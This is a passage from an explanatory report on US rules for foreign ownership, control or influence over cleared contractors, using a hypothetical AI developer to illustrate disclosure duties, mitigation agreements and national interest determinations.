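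The rules don't assign weights to these factors or set a score at which a company fails, so the government has to use judgment. The same shareholders might be acceptable for one contract but not for another. The imaginary developer's 7% Gulf holding might cause little concern if the contract were to maintain a model that summarised Secret logistics reports. It would cause more concern if the contract were to analyse intelligence about that Gulf state.

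DCSA would probably find that this developer is under FOCI, mainly because the Japanese corporation can appoint a director. The case still looks manageable because the corporation holds a minority stake, it appoints only one of the nine directors, and Japan is a US treaty ally. DCSA would most likely seek an agreement that keeps the corporation and its director away from classified work. A bad export-control record at the developer could change this assessment even if its ownership stayed the same.

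Such predictions are hard to test against past decisions because DCSA does not publish its reasoning in individual cases, and Jones found no federal source that publishes the number of cleared facilities operating under FOCI mitigation. DCSA is also changing how it handles cases. It plans to spend about $163 million on a new computer system for clearances, the first part of which deals mainly with vetting companies for FOCI before they enter the programme.

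### What state ownership adds

The Gulf state's holding is smaller than the Japanese corporation's and comes with no board seat, but it could attract more attention because government ownership is a separate factor, even when it is partial or indirect.

A state warrants different treatment from a private investor. Private shareholders usually want the company to make money, but a state may also want the company's technology or secrets, and has an intelligence service that can try to get them. It can also apply pressure without using its shares, for example by granting or refusing permits for a data centre. The legal test includes powers that sovereign funds could use in future, even though these funds often present themselves as purely financial investors and many may behave that way.

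A foreign government can own part of a company without controlling it, and the difference greatly affects the company's access to proscribed information. The Energy Department's contracting rules treat a company as effectively owned or controlled by a foreign government if that government has the power to control or influence the selection of the company's officers, directors or a majority of its board. The power can come from ownership, a contract or the operation of law, and the government need not have used it. On the facts given, two funds with 7% and no appointment rights would probably not meet this definition. A right to approve the next chief executive could meet it, even if the state bought no more shares.

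A reviewer would therefore focus on the funds' rights and on how closely the funds are connected. If the same ministry appoints the managers of both, treating them as independent small investors would make little sense. The reviewer might also look for other money from the same state. For example, an American venture fund that owns shares in the developer could have raised much of its own capital from the Gulf. If the state could direct that fund's votes, the state's real influence would exceed 7%.

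### Influence through debt, computing contracts and revenue

A company can be under FOCI even if it has no foreign shareholders. In that case, an AI developer's most likely sources of foreign influence are lenders, suppliers of computing power and large customers.

Debt can give a lender rights much like an owner's. Suppose the imaginary developer borrows $1 billion from a bank owned by the Gulf state, and the bank can convert the loan into 5% of the company. The developer would have to answer "yes" to the question on debts and explain what the bank would own after conversion. Conversion would raise the state's combined holding from 7% to nearly 12%. The reviewer would also look for covenants (conditions attached to the loan), especially any that let an outsider take over the company's operations. These would matter even if a default were unlikely, because the definition of FOCI covers powers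 that a foreign interest could use in the future.

A company that borrows from an American lender must still answer "yes" if a foreign person directly or indirectly owns or controls the lender.

Long computing contracts are harder to assess. Suppose the developer rents most of its computing power for seven years from a data-centre company that the Gulf state controls. The supplier gets no votes, but the developer would find it hard to refuse the supplier's demands if it could not train its next model elsewhere. Whether this amounts to FOCI would probably depend on the contract's terms and on how the developer did its classified work. A right to suspend service at short notice would be worrying if the developer needed that data centre to update a model on a military network. That right would matter much less if the classified work ran entirely on government hardware and the developer could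 do the updates elsewhere.

The revenue question has two thresholds, and the lower one, for a single foreign customer, is often the better guide to influence. If the developer's 18% comes from hundreds of thousands of subscribers in 60 countries, it exceeds the 15% threshold for total foreign revenue, but no customer has much power over the developer. If one foreign telephone company supplies 10% of revenue, that customer could demand product changes or threaten to leave at a bad moment. The developer would have to answer "yes" on both thresholds, and the reviewer would want to know how much losing that customer would harm the business.

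The NISPOM lists measures for influence that does not come from ownership. DCSA can combine them:

- changing or ending loans, contracts and other understandings with foreign interests
- reducing or diversifying income from abroad
- showing that the company could survive financially without the foreign interest
- paying off or otherwise resolving problem debt
- giving particular board members specific oversight duties
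- setting up a special committee of executives to oversee matters that affect classified contracts
- separating the part of the company that does classified work, physically or organisationally
- adopting special board resolutions.

The list is open-ended, so DCSA can accept other effective measures. The directive's version refers to "independent" board members, a sensible qualification because a director who negotiated the foreign loan would be a poor choice to supervise it.

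The developer could remove the conversion right and the takeover covenant from the Gulf bank's loan, and perhaps refinance it with an American lender once it had the money. Its dependence on the telephone company might be harder to reduce quickly, but the developer could show that it had enough cash to keep operating if it lost the contract. Neither step would interfere much with its research.

The computing contract would be the hardest to fix. A developer can renegotiate suspension rights, but replacing the supplier could take years if other data centres are full. The most practical measure is probably separation, in which the developer does its classified work, and any training needed to support it, on computers that the Gulf company neither owns nor operates. A committee of executives would add some protection, but it could not provide computing power if the supplier cut the developer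 off.

### The duty to report changes

A fast-growing developer's answers on the SF 328 can go out of date within months. A cleared company must send an updated form when the information it has reported about FOCI changes materially. It need not repeat unchanged answers, but under the May 2025 instructions it must fully explain how the foreign influence has changed since its last submission.

For the imaginary developer, a second board seat for the Japanese corporation would plainly be material. New shares that raised the Gulf funds' stake from 7% to 11% would probably be material too, as would sales growth that made one foreign customer the source of more than 5% of revenue. The NISPOM section on reporting does not set a percentage for materiality. A developer in doubt has good reason to report, because DCSA may take a failure to report as a sign that the company can't be trusted to follow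 the rules.

A cleared company must report discussions that may reasonably lead to effective foreign ownership or control, even before a deal is signed. When it starts negotiating a merger, acquisition or takeover by a foreign interest, it must identify the prospective investor and the type of transaction and submit a plan for dealing with the FOCI. It must also provide copies of loan, purchase and shareholder agreements. If the company has received a Schedule 13D filed by an investor, it must pass on a copy. Investors must file this disclosure when they acquire more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares.

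A foreign investor buying 3% in an ordinary funding round would not normally lead to foreign control, so this duty to report in advance might not apply. The developer would still be wise to tell DCSA before closing if the investor was to receive unusual rights. CFIUS approval would not decide the outcome of DCSA's review, which is separate. Disclosure is also a concern for companies without clearances, because the Defense Department proposed wider requirements in May 2026 in the Federal Register's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2026).

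DCSA can also revisit its decision when the company has done nothing new. Volume 2 of the manual lists a foreign intelligence threat as an example of a changed condition. If American agencies discovered that the Gulf state had begun recruiting spies in AI laboratories, DCSA could impose stricter terms on a developer whose shareholders had not changed. Conversely, DCSA may decide that a contractor is no longer under FOCI after an investor sells its shares or gives up its rights.

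### Challenging a finding

A company can dispute a finding of FOCI. The responsible agency must tell it which appeal channels are available, but the FOCI sections of the directive and the NISPOM do not name the person who hears an appeal, set a deadline or describe the steps. *The Discretionary Nature of Facility Clearance Appeals*, by National Security Law Firm, which has an interest in attracting clients who want to appeal, says that reconsideration has no fixed timeline and that the outcome is discretionary. It also says that success depends on correcting the faults that led to the denial, and that a company may apply again once it has done so.

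An appeal seems most useful when DCSA has made a factual mistake, such as treating a private fund as state-owned, which the developer could correct with the fund's ownership records. The developer would have a weaker case if it accepted the facts and argued only that DCSA had judged the risk too harshly, because the rules leave that judgment to the agency. It would then probably do better to change the arrangement that caused the concern. For example, if the Japanese corporation gave up its board seat and its right to appoint a director, three of the six "yes" answers could become "no", provided the corporation kept no other power over the developer's decisions.

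## The agreements that limit a foreign owner's power

A company under FOCI can usually still get a clearance if it and its foreign investors accept limits on the investors' power. When the influence comes from shares, the limits range from a resolution that the company's board passes to an agreement under which an investor gives up its votes. All keep the investor away from classified information, but they differ mainly in how much say the investor keeps in the rest of the business.

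Several of the measures add an outside director to the board, a cleared US citizen with no earlier tie to the company or its foreign owner. An inside director represents the foreign owner. An officer director is a cleared senior executive who sits on the board.

| Measure | Usual trigger | Effect on the board | What the foreign holder keeps | Classified access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The holder cannot elect or appoint a director | None | Its shares and votes | No special limit |
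| Special board resolution | As above, but with foreign debts, suppliers or other ties that need controls | None | Its shares and votes | No special limit |
| Security control agreement (SCA) | The holder has a right to board representation but not control | At least one outside director joins | Its votes and its inside director | No special limit |
| Special security agreement (SSA) | The holder effectively owns or controls the company | Outside directors outnumber inside directors | A minority of seats and a direct voice in the business | Proscribed information may require a separate finding |
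| Proxy agreement | As for an SSA | Three proxy holders join and inside directors leave | Legal title, profits and consent rights over a few major decisions | No special limit |
| Voting trust | As for an SSA | Three trustees join and inside directors leave | Profits and the same consent rights, but not legal title | No special limit |

### Board resolutions

A board resolution may be enough when a foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director and no other right to a seat. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, an overview for companies, gives the example of a British citizen who owns 10% of the voting shares but cannot appoint anyone to the board.

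In the resolution, the board identifies the shareholder, describes the type and number of its shares, and acknowledges the company's security obligations. It certifies that the shareholder does not need classified information and will not get it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the board also certifies that the company will not let the shareholder or its representatives hold positions that might let them influence classified work. The company gives copies of the resolution to its directors and key managers, and the board certifies to DCSA each year that the resolution is still effective.

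This costs the investor very little. It keeps its votes, and most passive investors never expected to see classified information anyway.

The NISPOM mentions "special board resolutions" among the measures for influence that does not come from ownership, but doesn't describe them. The fullest public account is ISI's *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, a guide from a company that sells compliance services. ISI calls the special resolution the most common FOCI measure and says DCSA uses one when a company has foreign investors, lenders or suppliers but no foreign owner on its board, and an ordinary resolution would be too weak. *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023), a presentation by the head of DCSA's vetting division, also links it to minority ownership and operational risks. The presentation's chart is unclear about whether the investor can have control,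 since one column rules it out and the next mentions it.

A special resolution requires much more paperwork. The company attaches lists of its foreign shareholders, its foreign creditors, the businesses it controls, and the foreign suppliers it uses on classified contracts. Each listed shareholder, creditor and supplier becomes a "covered person", whom the company must keep out of any position that could harm its classified work. The company also writes a quality management plan explaining how it checks that foreign software and products do not endanger its classified contracts. The company needs no outside directors, so responsibility falls on the senior management official and the facility security officer.

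The list of suppliers could be difficult for an AI developer to complete, because it must record the foreign percentage of the final product delivered to the government. That requirement is reasonable for a product such as a radio, but there is no obvious way to calculate the percentage for an AI model whose developer may have used foreign-made chips for training, foreign contractors to label data, and open-source code from dozens of countries.

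### Security control agreements

DCSA normally moves up to a security control agreement (SCA) when a foreign investor has a right to board representation but the company remains under American control. It gives the example of a Danish corporation whose 25% stake entitles it to appoint directors.

The share of votes needed to elect a director depends on the company's voting rules, so the percentages in DCSA's examples are not thresholds. Some companies use cumulative voting, in which a shareholder can put all its votes behind one candidate. If nine directors are elected together this way, anyone with more than a tenth of the votes could elect one. Under ordinary voting, a holder with 40% might elect nobody if the other shareholders voted together. Investors in private companies often avoid depending on these rules by negotiating a contractual right to a board seat.

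Under a Security Control Agreement (SCA), the foreign holder keeps its director, known as an inside director, who can vote on budgets, products and other ordinary business but gets no access to classified information. According to *FOCI Mitigation* (O'Casey and Tzinova, 2024), a podcast by two Holland & Knight lawyers, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does not vet inside directors, because they represent the foreign owner.

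The eCFR text requires at least one outside director, but actual agreements can require more. The *Security Control Agreement* in Law Insider's online contract database requires at least as many outside directors as inside directors. O'Casey and Tzinova write that outside directors must always outnumber inside ones. A company negotiating an SCA should therefore probably plan for more than one outside director.

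An SCA is attractive mainly because it does not limit access to classified information. A developer under an SCA can seek a Top Secret clearance and handle compartmented intelligence on the same terms as an American-owned competitor.

### Special security agreements

An SSA is for a company that a foreign interest effectively owns or controls. Majority ownership is the clearest case, but a smaller stake with strong enough rights could also qualify.

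The owner keeps a "direct voice" in managing the business but cannot have a majority of the board. DCSA describes a typical board of three outside directors, one or two officer directors and one or two inside directors, so an owner that would otherwise have filled every seat would have at most two out of seven. The owner keeps its other rights as owner, while the outside directors monitor its decisions. The company can also keep relying on its owner for money and support, which a proxy agreement would not allow.

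In return, the company may need a national interest determination, a finding that access is consistent with national security, before it can access proscribed information. It can handle ordinary Secret information without one.

### Proxy agreements and voting trusts

Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner keeps legal title to its shares but gives its voting rights to cleared US citizens whom the government has approved. DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, a template from which the agency negotiates, calls for at least three of these proxy holders. They all join the board, can appoint and remove the other directors, and may not take direction from the owner. The company must be able to stay in business without the owner's support.

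A voting trust works in almost the same way as a proxy agreement, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the trustees. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, ranks the proxy agreement as the most intrusive measure, although the transfer of title can make a voting trust seem more severe. The ranking makes little practical difference, since DCSA describes the two arrangements as "substantially identical" and neither limits the company's access to classified information.

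The proxy holders do not have complete control. The NISPOM allows an agreement to require the owner's consent for decisions such as:

- selling or disposing of the company's assets, or a substantial part of them
- pledging, mortgaging or otherwise encumbering its assets or shares
- merging, consolidating or reorganising the company
- dissolving it
- filing for bankruptcy.

DCSA's template gives the owner less power over borrowing than this list suggests. Proxy holders can pledge the company's assets without the owner's consent to raise working capital or pay for capital improvements. An AI developer might therefore be able to borrow against its existing chips to build a data centre, even if its owner objected.

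On the other matters, the template gives the owner more than a veto. If the owner requests in writing a merger, sale or dissolution of the company, the proxy holders must take the steps needed to approve it, after consulting the owner to ensure that it complies with US law. A foreign owner under a proxy agreement can therefore probably close the company, although it cannot choose the chief executive. The owner can also sell its shares, as long as DCSA is told before anyone signs a sales agreement.

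The template proxy agreement entitles the foreign owner to dividends, financial reports and written answers to its questions about those reports. The owner meets the proxy holders once a year, with an agenda that DCSA has approved beforehand, and any suggestions it makes there are not binding.

### Choosing between a voice and access

An SSA and a proxy agreement are alternatives for the same kind of company. An SSA gives the foreign owner a say in the company but limits the company's access to the most sensitive information, while a proxy agreement removes the owner's say and leaves access unrestricted. *FOCI* (Koleff, 2025), a presentation by the security director of a company under a proxy agreement, gives the rule of thumb that Secret work calls for an SSA and Top Secret work for a proxy agreement. This is roughly right, although a company under an SSA can sometimes get Top Secret access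 through a national interest determination.

The best agreement for an owner depends on why it bought the company. A foreign defence group that wants Pentagon contracts can do well under a proxy agreement, because it still collects the profits. O'Casey and Tzinova say foreign companies put up with such arrangements because classified contracts are lucrative.

A proxy agreement looks worse for a corporation that buys an AI developer. The corporation probably wants to put the models into its own products, learn how the developer trains them and influence what the developer builds next. Under the agreement, it could buy access to the models on commercial terms, but so could any other customer. It therefore has good reason to prefer an SSA, even if the developer loses some intelligence work.

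### Who can serve as an outside director or proxy holder

Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be US citizens living in the United States and hold clearances at the same level as the company's. The NISPOM also requires them to be "completely disinterested", with no prior involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. Having served in one of these roles does not count as prior involvement, so an outside director can be reappointed.

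The test is strict because DCSA's template excludes anyone who has had a contractual, financial or employment relationship with the company. A retired general who already sits on a developer's board as an ordinary independent director would fail it, as would a former consultant. Read literally, the template would also disqualify anyone who had ever paid for the developer's chatbot. DCSA is unlikely to apply it that way, but the developer would be wise to ask.

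DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, could approve a nominee with some prior involvement, for instance if the connection was old or distant. Its white paper *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) explains that the manual then in force allowed this. The current criteria contain no such exception.

According to the white paper, the agency did not expect to approve nominees who already served on more than three other boards, unless there was a good reason. It also wanted a mixture of skills, because security experts alone might enforce the agreement to the letter and let the business fail, and business executives alone might run it profitably without protecting its secrets. At an AI developer, it would presumably help if at least one outside director understood how models work. Otherwise the directors would have trouble judging whether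 a request from the foreign owner for, say, training logs was harmless.

The foreign owner nominates the people who will restrain it, but DCSA has to approve them, and other rules protect them once they are in office. O'Casey and Tzinova explain that the owner and the nominees negotiate pay in advance, including the conditions for any increase, so that the owner cannot use pay to pressure them later. Shareholders can usually dismiss directors at will, but the foreign owner needs a good reason and, except in rare emergencies, DCSA's prior approval.

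DCSA's template gives the owner even less influence over replacements. When a proxy holder leaves, the remaining proxy holders nominate a successor. The owner can veto the nominee without giving a reason, but if it vetoes three in a row, the third nominee takes the seat with DCSA's approval unless the owner appeals for reasonable cause.

These directors must protect the owner's financial interest, but the template defines their duty of good faith so that the US national interest comes first. O'Casey and Tzinova acknowledge that this can create tension with an owner who sees little of what the company is doing, and they recommend giving the owner high-level briefings after board meetings. Candidates are often retired generals and former senior officials. The lawyers estimated in 2024 that about 170 to 176 companies operated under such agreements, and they describe the field as one where people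 know one another. That helps companies find experienced candidates, but the people supervising foreign owners may depend on the same owners and law firms for their next appointment.

### The government security committee and annual review

A company under an SCA, SSA, proxy agreement or voting trust must set up a permanent committee of its board called the government security committee. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, together with any cleared officer directors. The committee makes sure the company has policies for protecting classified information and follows them, and that someone promptly investigates and reports any violation.

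The facility security officer is the committee's principal adviser and attends its meetings. Management selects this officer, but the committee's chair must agree to the appointment and any replacement, so a chief executive cannot quietly replace a security officer who objects to a profitable joint project with the foreign owner. Under DCSA's template, the company also appoints a technology control officer to advise the committee on export-controlled information.

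DCSA meets the committee at least once a year to discuss compliance and whether any controls need to change. The chair also submits an annual report on how the company is carrying out the agreement. The report must describe every breach, including accidental ones, and any changes to the company's security procedures, key managers, structure or ownership. Under the template for proxy agreements, it must also state the percentage of the company's income that comes from each classified contract and confirm that someone has reviewed the records of all visits and communications with the owner's group.

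Much of this depends on the company reporting its own failures, which is a weakness because DCSA carries out few of its required inspections. The penalties give the company some reason to report honestly. After a serious breach, the template allows the government to revoke the clearance, cancel classified contracts or move them to another company at the offender's expense, and bar the offender from all government contracts.

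SSAs and proxy agreements run for five years. The template allows a proxy agreement to continue for successive 30-day periods while the parties negotiate a new one. To end an agreement early, a company needs DCSA's approval to remove the special directors. O'Casey and Tzinova warn that this approval can take close to a year, even if the company has stopped doing classified work or has come under American ownership. A developer that accepted an agreement for one small contract could therefore remain bound by it long after the contract ended.

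### The four supplements and what they would require of a software company

The main agreement mostly covers the board, while up to four supplements cover daily operations. DCSA does not treat the mitigation as final until it has approved every supplement it requires. It can later revise a supplement without renegotiating the whole agreement.

A **technology control plan** sets out how the company will keep employees and visitors who are not US citizens from information they are not authorised to see. The measures in the eCFR text include special badges, escorts and separate work areas. At a software company, the equivalent measures are mostly permissions that control which engineers can open a code repository, read a government customer's logs or download a version of a model that the company has adapted for classified work. The plan applies to all foreign employees, including those with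 no connection to the foreign investor, so at an AI laboratory with many foreign researchers it could affect far more people than the rest of the agreement.

Under the **electronic communications plan**, the company must separate its networks from those of the foreign owner and the owner's affiliates. The company gives DCSA a detailed diagram showing which networks they share and which are off limits to the owner, and explains matters such as firewalls, remote administration and email servers. Kitzman says the plan allows monitoring of all communications between the company and its affiliates. Koleff's company may not share networks with the owner's group, and staff review emails between the two.

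A developer would have to look at its shared chat channels, video calls, code repositories and login systems. If the foreign owner is also a customer, every query its staff sent to the developer's model would seem to count as an electronic communication too, because DCSA's template defines the term so broadly. Reviewing millions of queries individually would be impractical, so the plan would need a separate arrangement for ordinary customer traffic, perhaps with automated checks and a block on any access beyond what other customers get.

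**Affiliated operations plan.** This plan covers services and business dealings between the company and the owner's group. DCSA's template sets different approval rules for different dealings:

| Dealing with the owner's group | Example at an AI developer | Approval under the proxy template |
|---|---|---|
| Shared employees | The owner lends the developer ten engineers | DCSA, in advance |
| Shared outside services | Both use the same law firm or IT provider | Majority of the security committee, subject to DCSA review |
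| Commercial arrangements | Joint research, or a contract to resell the model | Majority of the security committee, in advance |
| Other shared services and products | The owner runs the developer's payroll | DCSA, in advance |
| Owner's technology in classified work | The owner's database software handles government data | Notice to the contracting agency, unless it opts out |

Koleff describes a stricter practice at his company, which may not use software that its foreign parent has developed or customised. He also advises companies that use foreign technology to expect demands for full source code and a list of every software component. A developer owned by a large technology group might have to replace much of its internal software before starting classified work.

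**Facilities location plan.** A cleared company generally cannot share an address with its foreign parent or an affiliate. If their offices are close together, the company must give DCSA a plan showing where each is, and DCSA may ask for floor plans. A software company might be able to separate itself by renting another office, but separation is harder if it also keeps its servers in a building that its foreign owner runs.

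Companies must also control visits. DCSA's template counts a meeting anywhere in the world as a visit and requires a proxy holder to approve it beforehand. Employees may hold purely social meetings away from the office but must report them afterwards. Koleff requires seven days' notice for face-to-face meetings, even at a trade show, and an explanation of why a call would not do. Visitors from the owner's group wear a foreign visitor's badge even if they are US citizens.

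### Where DCSA has discretion

The NISPOM states only that a board resolution, SCA or SSA "may be adequate" in the circumstances it describes, and it does not guarantee that any particular measure will be enough. It also does not specify when a company under foreign control should get an SSA rather than a proxy agreement.

DCSA can sometimes choose a lighter measure than the descriptions suggest. Its predecessor accepted the SSL MDA Holdings SCA in Law Insider's database even though the shareholder it restrained owned the whole company. DCSA can also combine measures or devise others. The government reserves the right to impose any safeguard it considers necessary, including denying the clearance. ISI argues that DCSA relies on this power when it demands quality management plans, which the rule does not mention.

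Every FOCI mitigation measure must provide for annual certification and specify what the government can do if the company doesn't comply. No measure may prevent a company from obeying other agencies' rules, such as export controls. Under DCSA's standard terms, CFIUS mitigation is not FOCI mitigation, so DCSA cannot treat an agreement with CFIUS as a substitute.

DCSA can tighten the terms after the parties have signed, and under the proxy template the Defense Department's interpretation of the agreement is final.

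### Measures for the imaginary developer

The developer with a 12% Japanese shareholder and two Gulf state funds would most likely need an SCA. The Japanese corporation does not control the company, but it can appoint one of the nine directors, so a board resolution would not normally be enough. The Gulf funds hold 7% between them and have no board seats. DCSA could deal with them through a board resolution, or a special board resolution if it was also worried about the developer's foreign suppliers.

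The developer would have to recruit at least one outside director. None of its current directors would qualify, because they are already involved with the company. It could add a tenth seat or ask a current director to resign. The Japanese director could keep voting on ordinary business.

If the chief executive was the only cleared officer on the board, the security committee would have just two members, the chief executive and the new outside director. Directors appointed by American venture capital funds would not normally belong to it, since they are neither outside directors nor officers. DCSA might well ask for a second outside director so that the chief executive could not block the committee's decisions. Even so, the developer could tolerate this arrangement because it could still compete for Top Secret work.

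#### The Japanese stake rises to 55%

If the Japanese corporation bought another 43% of the developer from American investors, their share would fall from 81% to 38%. The corporation would then have a majority of the votes, and the developer would need an SSA or a proxy agreement.

Under a special security agreement (SSA), the board's nine seats might go to two representatives of the Japanese corporation, three outside directors, two cleared officers and two directors chosen by the American investors. The corporation would fill less than a quarter of the board despite owning more than half the company. Its representatives could still argue for its interests on products, budgets and research, but the developer might need a national interest determination to access proscribed information.

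Under a proxy agreement, the Japanese representatives would leave and three proxy holders would vote the 55% stake. DCSA's template assumes that one foreign shareholder owns the entire company, so the parties would have to adapt it. Another contract on Law Insider is a precedent for an agreement that covers only one holder's shares. It gives cleared US citizens voting control of the shares owned by Leonardo US. The American investors would keep their own votes, but the people with the majority of the votes would have to put the national interest ahead of the company's profits.

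A third option is to use both agreements at different levels. Koleff describes a corporate group whose American parent company operates under an SSA and whose subsidiaries operate under proxy agreements. The parent acts as a buffer between the subsidiaries and the foreign owner. It can provide services that a subsidiary asks for but cannot impose them. The subsidiary's security committee must approve anything involving the subsidiary's networks, its employees' pay or direct contact with its customers.

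The imaginary developer could copy this by putting its most sensitive work in a subsidiary under a proxy agreement, while the Japanese corporation kept its two seats on the parent's board. But the subsidiary would depend on the parent for the model and every update to it. Because a foreign owner would still have influence over the parent, the committee would need a way to check each update before it reached a classified network.

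#### A Gulf fund gains a board seat

Now suppose the Japanese stake stays at 12%, but the first Gulf fund, which holds 4% of the shares, negotiates the right to appoint a director. A board resolution would no longer normally be enough for the fund, even though its holding has not changed. The SCA would have to cover the fund as well as the Japanese corporation.

With two inside directors, the developer would need two outside directors if the numbers had to be equal, and three if outside directors had to be a majority. The same would apply if the fund appointed an American.

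DCSA might also want stricter terms than it would for a second private investor. A director appointed by the fund would learn about the developer's finances, hiring and research plans without seeing anything classified, and could be under pressure to pass that information to the state. The committee could withhold papers that touched on classified contracts, but it could hardly withhold the company's strategy from a board member. The fund might find it easier to give up the seat and keep its shares. If it instead insisted on a right to approve the chief executive, an SCA would probably no longer be available, because that right could amount to control by a foreign government.

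## Top Secret access and companies controlled by foreign governments

A developer with a Secret clearance may still be unable to receive the intelligence it most wants, because detailed reports on state hacking and espionage are often Top Secret or sensitive compartmented information (SCI). Under the Defense Department's 2020 NISPOM rule, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) retains authority over access to SCI. Intelligence agencies can write a less revealing version at a lower classification level, but it might name the country that wanted the developer's model weights without naming the employee that country's spies had approached.

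Top Secret information and SCI are proscribed information, and foreign ownership can restrict a company's access to it in two ways. A company under a special security agreement (SSA), which limits a controlling foreign owner to a minority of board seats, may need a national interest determination (NID), a finding that its access is consistent with national security. A federal statute also bars the Defense and Energy Departments from awarding contracts that require proscribed information to companies under a foreign government's control. Neither restriction normally affects a company whose foreign investment requires only a board resolution or a security control agreement (SCA).

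### How a national interest determination works

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company needs a NID when it is under FOCI, an agency requires it to have access to proscribed information, and the proposed mitigation is an SSA. The imaginary developer would need one if its Japanese shareholder's stake rose to 55% under an SSA and an agency then wanted it to do Top Secret work.

The process varies among agencies. One of the fuller public accounts is the Department of the Air Force's *National Interest Determinations* (2023), a handbook for its own staff, which divides the work into six steps:

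1. The programme manager checks whether the contract requires proscribed information and whether the company operates under an SSA.
2. The manager and the contracting officer prepare a request. It describes the company, its owners and the work, and explains how access would advance national security and whether the Air Force could meet the need some other way.
3. A senior acquisition official endorses the request.
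4. DCSA assesses the foreign influence and the counterintelligence threat, and consults any outside agency that controls the information.
5. The deciding official approves or refuses.
6. The programme manager or contracting officer informs DCSA, the Air Force's security office and the company.

The company cannot start this process. It may help prepare the request, but the government need not pursue a NID if it does not think the access is justified. The Air Force also ties the request to a legitimate government contract, although a research agreement can serve as the supporting document. A developer that wanted only briefings on threats to its weights would therefore face the same difficulty it had in finding a sponsor for its clearance.

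Three agencies have a say over particular kinds of proscribed information, whichever agency is buying the work.

| Information | Agency that must concur | Who makes the Air Force's final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Top Secret | None | Senior acquisition official |
| Special access programmes | None | Air Force special access office |
| SCI | ODNI | ODNI |
| Restricted Data | Department of Energy | Senior acquisition official |
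| Communications security | National Security Agency | Senior acquisition official |

The Air Force divides authority somewhat differently from the published rules. The regulation gives the decision to the cognizant security agency, which for most developers is the Defense Department. When the Information Security Oversight Office issued the regulation in 2018, it explained that DCSA's predecessor would decide on the department's behalf. In the Air Force's version, DCSA only makes a recommendation. This may still fit the regulation's wording, since the Air Force is part of the Defense Department, but a developer would be wise to find out early which official will sign.

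That official considers how much the mission would be harmed without the company, including whether any other supplier could do the work and how soon the government needs it. A developer with the only model capable of a task would have a strong case. The case is weaker for general-purpose work because the Pentagon has agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. The official also considers foreign interest in the technology, which is likely to be intense for a leading AI model.

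### The two 30-day periods

Once the controlling agency receives a request for concurrence, it has 30 days to agree or refuse in writing. If it needs more information, it must ask within those 30 days and agree on a plan and timetable with the agency handling the case. It must then send a written update every 30 days until it decides.

Only the first of these periods is a deadline for a decision, and it no longer applies after a request for clarification. The regulation sets no maximum for the time that follows. The periods also exclude the weeks or months that officials may spend preparing the request.

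A company that needs several kinds of information can start work with one kind before all its requests are decided. If the Energy Department agrees before ODNI does, the company can begin work with Restricted Data while its request for SCI is pending.

An agency's agreement can cover one contract, a programme or project, or all future access to the same category. The last option would be valuable to a developer that expected to update its models for many intelligence customers. Even a narrower agreement remains valid when the contract or SSA is renewed, if the access requirements and terms stay the same. But the Air Force requires a new request when a new order calls for proscribed information for work outside the original contract.

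### Refusals and changes of ownership

A controlling agency that refuses must give its reasons in writing to the agency handling the case. The company then cannot receive that category of information, though it may still receive others. Officials must also consider whether the reason for the refusal undermines the company's clearance as a whole or calls for stricter mitigation. For example, if ODNI refused SCI because it had learned that the Japanese owner's staff were working for a foreign intelligence service, DCSA could hardly leave the developer's Secret clearance unchanged.

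If the handling agency itself cannot make a favourable finding, it must consider a measure other than an SSA or reassess the company's eligibility. The Air Force suggests alternatives such as changing the contract, transferring it to another company, or replacing the SSA with a proxy agreement or voting trust, which give the owner's voting rights to cleared Americans. Its handbook provides for telling the contractor only whether the answer was yes or no, so a developer might have to ask its owner to give up control when it cannot explain exactly why.

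Under the NISPOM, as codified in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials must reconsider a company's approved access to SCI, Restricted Data or communications security information if they learn something adverse about the company, a threat assessment shows a risk to the information, the foreign influence changes materially, or the company's security record becomes less than satisfactory. They may then let the company continue, require different mitigation or end its access.

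The third circumstance is the most awkward for a company that raises money often. Suppose the developer has a NID based on a Japanese corporation's 55% ownership, and a Gulf state then buys 15% from the American shareholders. The Japanese corporation would still control the company, but ODNI would have agreed to a different set of owners. The developer would have good reason to raise the matter with DCSA before accepting the money.

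### Industry's case for abolishing the determination

Companies have long disliked NIDs. In 2017 the Information Security Oversight Office asked for comments on a draft of the current regulation and received seven sets, from companies, industry groups and law firms. Most comments concerned NIDs, and the commenters strongly recommended abolishing them. If NIDs remained, they wanted DCSA's predecessor to decide on the NID and the clearance together. They also wanted a presumption of approval for companies with good records, and decisions before agencies awarded contracts.

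The office's published reply lists these requests but gives little of the reasoning behind them. The complaint was evidently about delay and repetition, since the office acknowledged the "potential disruptions and burdens" of the earlier system. A company under an SSA already has outside directors, a security committee and annual reviews, so it would understandably resent having to justify its access again for each contract when an American competitor did not have to.

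The Information Security Oversight Office refused to abolish national interest determinations (NIDs) because some categories of information require officials to assess factors specific to that information. It rejected a presumption of approval as a potential risk to national security, and said no agency had the capacity to evaluate companies before a purchase began. It did agree to have officials decide on the NID at the same time as the clearance, let companies start using each category as soon as the relevant agency approved, and keep approvals in force through most renewals. The draft already included the 30-day deadline.

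The first reason is persuasive for SCI and nuclear weapons data, where ODNI and the Energy Department know things about the risks that DCSA may not. It is a weaker reason to require a NID for ordinary Top Secret information, which no outside agency controls. The promise of simultaneous decisions may also have had less effect than the office hoped. The Air Force's first step includes checking that the company already holds a clearance at the required level, which suggests that the NID often comes after the clearance.

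### The exemption for companies from four allied countries

Three months after the office published its reply, Congress gave part of the industry what it had asked for. Section 842 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 (in the notes to the U.S. Code's *§ 4874. Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government*) removed the NID requirement for certain companies under SSAs, effective 1 October 2020, for all five categories of proscribed information.

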